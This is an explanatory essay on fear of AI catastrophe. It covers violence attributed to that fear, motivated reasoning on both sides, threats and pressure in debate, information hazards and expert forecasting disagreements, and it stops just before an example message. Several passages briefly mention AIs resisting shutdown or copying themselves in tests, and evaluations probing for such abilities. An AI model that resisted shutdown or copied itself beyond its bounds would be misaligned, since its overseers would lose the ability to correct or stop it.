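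People have fewer ways to act on anxiety about AI than on anxiety about climate change. Someone anxious about the climate can at least insulate the house or give up flying, but there is no obvious household equivalent for AI.

### Leaving university and not saving

Some people have rearranged their lives because they believe AI may destroy humanity. In August 2025, *Forbes* reported that students had left Harvard and MIT for this reason. One took permanent leave from MIT because she was afraid AI might kill her before she could graduate, and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Soares told *The Atlantic* the same month that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

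Neither decision is a symptom of anything. The student gave up a degree to work on the danger she feared, which is closer to Joan's response than to Martin's. But such choices depend on a prediction about timing. If the prediction is wrong, a student can often go back to university, but a person who reaches 70 without savings has fewer options. Nobody has counted how many people have made such choices, and newspapers look for the most striking cases.

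### Threats and violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They also allege that he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the criminal complaint describes a document found on him that discussed "our impending extinction".

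He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His public defender told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). She has since said he was in acute psychosis at the time. The judge at his bail hearing accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public, Courthouse News reports. In July the case was still awaiting a preliminary hearing, which comes before any trial.

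If the document is his, it is evidence of the reason he would have given for an attack, but weaker evidence of the cause. Psychosis can build on any current fear, and a man in that state might have acted on another fear if he had never heard of AI risk. But he might have hurt nobody if he hadn't believed that extinction was close. We can't tell from one case which of these is true.

Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone previously associated with the protest group Stop AI, *Wired* reported. The group says it is committed to non-violence.

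News reports also mention AI in connection with the Zizians, a small group of mostly young computer scientists whom outsiders named after Jack "Ziz" LaSota. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a California landlord, who was killed three years later. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. A US border agent and another member died in a shootout in Vermont.

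In February 2026, seven members were in jail awaiting trial on charges ranging from trespassing to murder. In June, prosecutors also charged Zajko with murdering her parents, which she denies, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). LaSota's lawyers reject both the name Zizian and the claim that the group is a cult.

Reporters say the Zizians appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI. None of the people killed was an AI developer. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) attributes Zajko's estrangement from her parents to disagreements about her lifestyle. The published accounts of the charges do not establish that fear of AI motivated any of the killings, so the group is a poor example of how that fear affects people.

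Eight people stand accused in the Altman and Zizian cases. If 12 per cent of American adults expect AI to be extremely bad, as in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, that is about 30 million people. In October 2025 a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence drew more than 100,000 signatures within weeks. Almost everyone who fears an AI catastrophe therefore either acts lawfully or doesn't act. A company's security staff still have reason to worry, since a single attacker can do harm, but the belief is nearly useless for identifying who is dangerous.

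### Advice on living with the belief

Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic worry teaches people to notice when worrying no longer leads to decisions, and to tolerate questions they can't answer. Therapists don't have to persuade them that catastrophe is impossible. Cuijpers and colleagues (2014) pooled 41 studies of psychological treatment for generalised anxiety disorder and found a large benefit (g = 0.84), though many comparison groups were on a waiting list. Those patients worried mostly about things like health, money and family. Nobody appears to have run a trial with people who fear extinction from AI.

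A therapist may also share the client's worry. BACP's *The impact of AI on people at work*, an article for British counsellors, describes them as supporting clients through the changes AI brings while staying alert to its effects on their own jobs.

People in AI safety have also written advice, mostly as essays. In a 2022 LessWrong post, Anna Salamon questioned treating AI risk like an ordinary emergency. A person can go without sleep for a night to deal with a fire, but can't live that way for years. That same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, suggested that people aim to improve humanity's odds a little, however poor they are, and warned against desperate, unethical schemes. His advice gives pessimists an achievable goal, but it could just as easily drive readers who take his forecast on trust to despair.

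The common advice to take action has some support from climate research. Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students and found that climate anxiety was less strongly linked to depression in those who took part in collective action. The link was no weaker in those who took individual action, such as recycling. Being with other people may help, or depressed students may be less able to attend meetings.

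Action can also add to the strain. Maria Ojala (2012) studied 293 Swedish 12-year-olds and found that those who coped with climate change by concentrating on solving it felt worse in general. Children who relied on meaning-focused coping, such as trusting that others were also working on the problem, felt better and were still engaged with it. For Martin, this suggests joining a group, taking on a modest, specific task, and leaving the rest to others.

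Someone who has been unable to sleep or work for weeks, or who is thinking about suicide or hurting somebody, needs professional help quickly, however likely an AI catastrophe is.

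## Motivated reasoning among the worried and the dismissive

People who fear an AI catastrophe sometimes suspect that those who don't are protecting their salaries or peace of mind. Some sceptics reply that predicting the end of the world brings attention and a sense of purpose. Both groups are accusing their opponents of motivated reasoning, which means searching for or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

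In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate answer, whatever it is, from wanting a particular answer. People who want a particular answer try to build a case for it that would convince an impartial observer, and if they fail, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different evidence.

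### How a wish affects reasoning

The bias can begin with what people look for. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When the participants then recalled episodes from their own lives, the first group came up with more introverted memories. But the effect had limits. In a related study, extraverts still rated themselves as more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they had been led to think was desirable.

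People also demand more proof of unwelcome conclusions, and they stop looking once they have the answer they want. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. It was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer to see if the colour would change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant they were healthy.

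Someone who hopes that AI is safe might read a report of a disobedient AI closely, checking how the researchers ran the test until she finds a flaw, but read only the summary of a reassuring report. Someone already sure that AI will kill everyone might do the reverse. The flaws they find may be real, so the bias can feel like ordinary care.

Wanting to be accurate reduces bias somewhat. Kunda cites experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these studies, it made no difference if people learned this only after seeing the evidence. Expecting to justify their judgements also didn't prevent errors that people didn't know how to avoid, such as those caused by the availability heuristic.

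### Disagreement without a motive

In the 1970s, critics argued that all the experiments on motivated reasoning could have a simpler explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions because these fit what they already believed, whether or not they wanted them to be true. Different starting beliefs can certainly lead people to different conclusions, even when they have no motive to prefer one.

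Suppose that Joan puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and Ruth puts it at 3 per cent. Both read that an AI tried to stop its developers from switching it off during a test. They agree that this result is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, each should multiply her odds by three:

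- Joan's odds go from 20:80 to 60:80, so her probability rises to 60/140, or about 43 per cent.
- Ruth's odds go from 3:97 to 9:97, so her probability rises to 9/106, or about 8.5 per cent.

They are now about 34 points apart instead of 17, although they read the same report, agreed on how strong it was and made no mistakes. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that one of them was in denial.

Now they read a second report that is equally strong but points the other way. Each should divide her odds by three, which returns them to where they started. The table shows what happens if each of them ignores the report that contradicts her.

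| | Joan | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before either report | 20% | 3% |
| After both reports, weighing them equally | 20% | 3% |
| After both reports, counting only the one that supports her view | 43% | 1% |

It can be reasonable to weigh evidence unevenly, even though this looks more like motivated reasoning. A physicist is right to check a supposed perpetual motion machine for a hidden battery, though she wouldn't inspect an ordinary motor so closely. The calculation also can't show where the 20 per cent and the 3 per cent came from, and either could be the result of wishful thinking years earlier.

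A better test keeps the evidence the same and changes only whether its conclusion is welcome. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies public disputes over facts, proposes such experiments to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. In 2012 he and colleagues showed Americans a video of a demonstration. They told half the viewers that it took place outside a clinic and opposed abortion, and the other half that it took place outside a military recruitment centre and opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers who sympathised with the supposed cause tended to see a peaceful protest, while those who opposed the cause tended to see protesters blocking and threatening people. Kahan attributes such results to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to dismiss information when accepting it would threaten one's place in a group.

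### Motives on both sides

An engineer at an AI company has a financial reason to dismiss the risk from AI, because she may lose her job if a government halts development. Other people may prefer to believe that their children will be safe, or persuade themselves that whatever is coming will be good. Kunda cites a 1960 study in which people who became convinced that an event was likely then saw it as more desirable.

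People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call solution aversion. In an experiment they published in 2014, Republicans read a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. When the proposed remedy was government regulation, 22 per cent accepted the forecast, compared with 55 per cent when the remedy relied on the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. In another experiment, however, when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen. Because halting AI development would require a powerful government, a libertarian might similarly doubt that AI is dangerous.

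People can also be more willing to believe a warning when they like the proposed remedy. Someone who already wants to break up technology companies has a reason to welcome evidence that their products are dangerous. Others can benefit financially from alarm. Donors who fear extinction pay some researchers' salaries, and a company head who calls his product dangerous is also advertising its power. A campaigner who thinks the next few years will decide humanity's future may enjoy feeling that her work matters more than almost anyone else's. If her friends share her view, she could lose their respect or even their friendship by changing her mind.

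Past statements can make it harder for people on either side to change their minds. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task and then tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Students who did this for a dollar later rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 among students who hadn't had to praise it. According to Kunda, later research found that attitudes shift in this way when people feel they chose freely and could foresee a bad result. A writer who predicts extinction in a book and a scientist who has spent years ridiculing the idea have both made far more public commitments than those students did.

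In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that attributing a belief to motivated reasoning becomes circular if the only evidence for the motive is that the belief would be useful to the person who holds it. A critic who says that an engineer dismisses the danger of AI to protect her salary needs evidence that she would think differently if her salary were not at stake.

### How Germans read statistics about AI

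Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, ran an experiment close to the kind Kahan recommends. They showed German adults figures from a supposed study and asked which of two options had done better. One set of figures was about applications for parking permits.

| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
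|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks satisfied more people in total, but the AI satisfied a larger share, 83 per cent compared with 78 per cent. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Someone who is bad at percentages should do equally badly whatever the labels, so the comparison separates poor arithmetic from the influence of people's views about AI.

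The 1,692 participants had already answered questions about their attitudes to AI. With the neutral labels, these attitudes made no difference to who got the right answer. With the real labels, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels. Those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely to choose it.

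In a second study, with 2,464 participants, a similar pattern appeared for figures on the safety of self-driving cars. A third set of figures compared psychiatric experts with an AI at predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. Here, unwelcome figures again led to more mistakes, but welcome ones didn't lead to fewer. Whether participants wanted stricter regulation of AI had little effect, except with the prisoner figures. This finding about regulation is uncertain because it rests on a single survey question, and a different question, about who should judge AI's benefits, produced larger effects.

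The experiments are good evidence that people misread figures about AI when the figures conflict with their attitudes, but the cause may not be a wish for those attitudes to be right. Only 52 per cent of the answers about parking permits were correct, when guessing would give about 50 per cent, so many participants were probably guessing. Someone who is guessing and expects computers to be more efficient than clerks will choose the AI because of that expectation. Hemesath and Tepe accept that people may give less weight to results that contradict their beliefs, and suggest testing this by varying who produced the figures. Their main analysis also combines people who like AI with people who don't, so it doesn't show which group misread more.

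Nobody can run the same test on the risk of extinction, because there is no table from which to read the correct answer.

### What experts know and what they fear

Some people may dismiss AI risk out of ignorance rather than motivated reasoning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers about their views and their knowledge of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

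Respondents who knew more about the subject were generally more worried. Among those who said they knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

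The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they alone could produce much of the link. The link was also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Knowing a term can also reflect which communities someone spends time in. An engineer who has heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal behind the AI in Roko's argument, may have picked it up on LessWrong along with the community's fears.

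In the same data, the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could take this to mean the opposite, that alarm comes from ignorance of engineering, but that would be just as speculative.

Field also had some respondents read a short warning about advanced technology and others a short news article about AI that mentioned no such danger. Their views barely changed, with no clear difference between the two groups. This gives little support to the idea that experts would worry if they knew the arguments, but people learn much less from a few minutes' reading than from studying a subject, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

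The answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that they can't. *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* quotes Kahan's argument that a cluster of beliefs is suspicious when the beliefs have no logical connection, such as beliefs about whether nuclear waste is safe and whether the death penalty deters murder. The beliefs in Field's clusters are connected, since an AI with its own goals would be harder to switch off.

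Wishes may have played a larger part in one result. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts who wanted highly capable AI soon averaged 3.4 for the statement that people can always turn AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted anyone to build it. But trusting the off switch is also a good reason to want AI sooner. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan describes the relation between political motives and expert judgement as unsettled, so we can't assume that an expert's opinion is free of such motives.

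### Where arguments about extinction diverge

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers and looked for the premises on which each pair conflicted. The table leaves out disagreements that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one.

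| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. About two-thirds of the basic disagreements were over cause and effect or forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could leave no second chance.

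This is evidence against the charge that optimists don't care whether people die, but much weaker evidence about other motives. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. If Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, wishes should have the most influence on claims that nobody can check yet, such as forecasts. But honest people with different starting beliefs would also disagree about forecasts.

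The method also has limits. The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the models had to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. The speakers may have been convinced by reasons they never gave on air.

### Partisan division over AI

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes over forecasts could harden into identity conflicts. This may have begun in disputes over AI's economic effects. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues. The researchers sorted people into four groups by how they expected AI to affect things like jobs and prices. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These views were associated with political preferences,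 although Dolan gives no figures for the size of the gap.

The national survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that AI had not become a polarised issue, and Engagious's conservative and liberal focus groups supported the same safety measures. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because voters can divide along party lines over protecting jobs while agreeing on safety tests. In Germany, Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial difference between left and right in how attitudes to AI affected the way people read the tables.

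A partisan gap wouldn't prove motivated reasoning either. A voter who has long distrusted employers will expect them to use AI to cut jobs, and she may have good reasons for her distrust. An experiment could show more directly whether group identity matters. Wang (2026) registered one in August, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which is due to finish in November. Participants think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group, or neither, and then divide $100 among four organisations that address different effects of AI. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment could miss a difference in how the identity groups respond if it is smaller than about half a standard deviation.

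### Whether denial protects people's feelings

Many psychologists have assumed that people reject unwelcome facts to avoid the discomfort of believing them. If so, people who can tolerate bad feelings should find such facts easier to accept. Petrova (2026), in *New research challenges a major theory about political bias*, describes how Filip Kiil tested this with claims about immigration in three surveys of more than 4,100 Danish voters.

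In the first survey, belief in claims that suited people's politics was 31 percentage points higher than belief in claims that didn't. The gap was just as large among people who usually accepted their emotions. In the second survey, half the participants listened to a recording that guided them through accepting an unpleasant sensation. They reported more acceptance afterwards, but they were no more willing to believe unwelcome facts from Denmark's national statistics office.

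In the second survey, people who habitually accepted their emotions did believe unwelcome facts more, but this link did not clearly reappear in the third. The theory also predicted that people who habitually reinterpret situations to feel better would be the most biased, but in the third survey they were slightly less biased than others.

These findings weaken the claim that people dismiss AI risk to protect themselves from dread, and give campaigners little reason to think that calming an audience will persuade it. But the evidence is indirect, because people reading a statistic about immigration aren't being warned that they may die. Warnings about extinction could still trigger Witte's fear control. The recording also raised acceptance by only about 6 points on a 100-point scale, which may have been too little to matter.

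### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A person's motive for holding a belief does not show whether the belief is true. Suppose Ruth dismisses the danger of AI because she owns shares in an AI company, and she argues that engineers can always cut the power to a data centre. Whether they can depends on the data centre and on where else the AI is running, and someone with no shares could make the same argument. Similarly, Joan may have joined a campaign because she was lonely, but AI could still be as dangerous as she thinks.

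Motives matter more when a speaker asks people to take her word for something. If Ruth would have called AI safe whatever she had found, her opinion is equally likely in a safe world and a dangerous one. By Bayes' theorem, hearing it should not shift a listener's estimate of the danger in either direction. Likewise, a listener who learns that a forecaster would have predicted doom whatever the evidence should return to the estimate she had before she heard him, which may not have been low.

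Most people can't check technical claims about AI, so they have to rely on other people's opinions. An opinion is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an engineer gives up valuable shares to warn about her company's product, or a safety researcher says that the danger she built her career on is smaller than she thought.

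## What fear and pressure do to debate about AI

A threat gives someone a motive to agree without giving her any evidence. Suppose Ruth's manager says he will fire her if she calls AI dangerous again. She now has a reason to keep quiet, but she has learned nothing about AI. Logicians call this an appeal to force, or *argumentum ad baculum* ("argument from the stick"). A logic guide from Lander University gives the example of Saint Bernard, who called Christians to arms by implying that God would punish those who didn't fight, which gave them an incentive to fight but no evidence that the war was justified.

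A warning, by contrast, can contain evidence. An engineer who tells Ruth that an AI copied itself onto another computer during a test gives her a new fact to consider. If he says only that AI will kill her, she has just his opinion, which is only as reliable as his judgement.

According to Palomar College's *Appeal to Force (Ad Baculum)*, a message is a threat only if the speaker would cause the harm personally. By that definition, people who pass on Roko's basilisk are giving a warning, so listeners can ask them for evidence.

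People can't believe things on command, but Casey (2020), in *The Persuasive Force of the Ad Baculum*, suggests that a threat can still help win an argument because its real target is a third party. For example, a blackmailed senator can announce his support for a bill he thinks is bad, and people who don't know about the blackmail may take this as a sign that the bill is good.

Pressure had a similar effect before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. When their managers recommended a delay, a NASA official said he was "appalled". The managers then overruled the engineers and endorsed the launch, and all seven crew members died. The official inquiry found that the people who made the final decision hadn't known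 that Thiokol first recommended a delay.

The same could happen with AI. If engineers at an AI company hide their fears to keep their jobs, or campaigners hide their doubts to keep their friends, outsiders who count opinions will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

### How unlikely a danger must be before we can ignore it

Price, a philosopher, was replying to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called the warnings "fearmongering narratives".

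Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on how much risk of extinction from AI we should accept. A critic who is 99 per cent sure that AI will never threaten humanity still allows a 1 per cent chance that it will, which is 100,000 times higher than that limit. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside have the heavier burden of proof.

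One objection is that this would make us take any sufficiently terrible story seriously, however unlikely, as in Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we have to rely on experts to identify serious warnings, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply is good only if the experts' estimates are reliable.

*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes a stricter test. Before a story about enormous stakes sways us, we should be able to set a minimum for its probability and a maximum for its impact. We should also look for other hypotheses with an equal or larger expected impact. The mugger's story fails this test because nobody can show its probability is above any particular minimum.

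Price's principle helps identify which risks deserve attention, but not what to do about them. A doctor will order a blood test on a slight suspicion of heart disease but needs much better evidence before operating. Similarly, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would easily justify research and safety tests. Whether it would justify a worldwide halt also depends on what the world would lose by halting and whether the halt would work.

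Calling a warning about AI "fearmongering" can be a way to avoid discussing how great the danger is. The word implies that the speaker is exaggerating the danger to scare people. If the danger is as great as she thinks, she isn't exaggerating, so a critic who uses the word has assumed what is in dispute. The charge is fair if the critic first shows that she is wrong about the danger and ought to know it.

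*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises another argument by the *Nature* editors, that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates discussion of AI's risks and regulation. This argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, and someone who dismissed the whole editorial as name-calling would be avoiding it.

### Treating doubt as a moral failing

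Price calls the editors' dismissive attitude "little short of reckless". On the other side, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that when people prevent an AI that would have saved lives, the resulting deaths are "a form of murder". Someone who is unsure about AI may be accused of endangering humanity by one side and of killing patients by the other, which gives her a reason to hide her doubts from both.

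People often go along with a group even when nobody threatens them. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. When everyone else gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with it about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they agreed with the group only about a quarter as often. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people and found similar conformity, both about lines and about political statements.

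These were small groups of strangers, so the results don't show how many people hide their views about AI. But they suggest that a community loses a lot when it silences its only doubter, because others may have been waiting for someone to speak first.

Doubt can also be negligent. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like drivers, should consider what will happen if they make a mistake. A doctor who sends home a man with chest pain without examining him deserves blame for failing to check, even if the man turns out to be healthy. But a sceptic who has studied the arguments about AI and remains unconvinced hasn't been reckless, even if she is wrong.

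### Diagnosing an opponent's motives

The *Nature* editors compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" and suggested that it helps technology companies attract investment. People also question the motives of those who fear AI. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post argued that AI safety researchers may be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

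Swoboda and colleagues examined the factual claim behind the editors' accusation. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that the rapid development that followed made more people worry. They also point out that many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had no obvious financial interest in AI companies.

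One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so there is reason to check the argument carefully.

Accusing people of bad motives can make others doubt their claims. In two experiments by Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018), 638 people read scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence, on the scientist or on both. Attacks on the scientist reduced support for the claims about as much as attacks on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest reduced it about as much as alleged fraud. A critic who can't find a flaw in an argument about AI may therefore still reduce support for it by mentioning who pays the person making it.

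Readers still need to know about conflicts of interest, and Price accepts that motives matter when they affect the credibility of advice. A critic can mention someone's motives and also answer their argument.

### Keeping dangerous ideas quiet

In 2011 Nick Bostrom published a paper on information hazards, which are risks that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Swoboda and colleagues describe a case that would qualify, in which researchers showed in 2022 that an AI designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The researchers published the warning but withheld details that could have helped someone make the weapons.

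Warning people safely is harder when the argument itself is the dangerous information. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it feared that some results could help others build dangerous AI sooner. That may have been sensible, but it meant outsiders could not check or build on the results it withheld.

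Someone who claims to have a secret reason for expecting a catastrophe is asking people to trust him. His claim deserves some weight if he has been reliable, but nobody else can check his reasoning for mistakes. Secrecy can also protect a bad idea from criticism, as when the ban on discussing the basilisk removed counterarguments.

There is little good evidence on how often secrecy prevents harm, because people rarely learn what would have happened without it. One compromise is to let independent experts see the material. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two research groups to leave experimental details out of their papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. After reading revised versions a few months later, it recommended publishing both. A similar board could examine a secret argument about AI and report whether it was sound, though outsiders would have to trust the board.

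### When the alarm turns out to be false

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember this as a false alarm may take the company's later warnings less seriously.

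Most research on false alarms is about weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from tornadoes in the United States were 12 to 29 per cent higher in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The analysis adjusted for many of the other ways the areas may have differed.

Other studies found that false alarms had less effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not clearly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost led to better decisions.

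A warning that gives a probability is also fairer to the person who issues it. Suppose an adviser warns of ten unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 10 per cent chance of coming true. There is a 35 per cent chance that none of them will come true. People who remember the warnings but not the probabilities may then call him an alarmist, although his estimates were correct.

False alarms about extinction are especially hard to interpret, because anyone alive to judge such warnings has only seen them fail, and would have seen the same record even if the danger had been considerable. But if a campaigner says that AI will kill everyone by a certain date and that date passes, people have good reason to trust her next date less.

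### Eight weeks of argument

If pressure and hostility were the main reason people disagree about AI, a long and friendly discussion should bring them closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a test of this from April and May 2023. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined in the study as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 concerned participants included AI safety researchers. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields.

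The participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

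The two groups agreed about some things, as their median answers show.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100? | 88% | 90% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 32% | 1% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (final estimate) | 20% | 0.12% |
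| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |
| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would become far more capable than people in every area. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

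These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but on average participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023.

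This was a small study of people selected because they disagreed, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to recruit the concerned group. The study shows that disagreement can survive a polite discussion, but it does not show that pressure is harmless. It also suggests that people can agree on action without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. By the end, even the lowest estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, one in a million, was ten times Price's crude limit.

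An earlier and larger tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, although the tournament's superforecasters had given this only a 2.3 per cent chance and its experts 8.6 per cent. Across all the subjects in the tournament, however, forecasters who did better on short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction.

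The 2023 estimates are out of date, since participants made them just after the release of GPT-4. The closest follow-up is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

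The experts also estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the questions differed and this was not an adversarial collaboration.

### How to assess a frightening argument

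Suppose Ruth receives this invented message:

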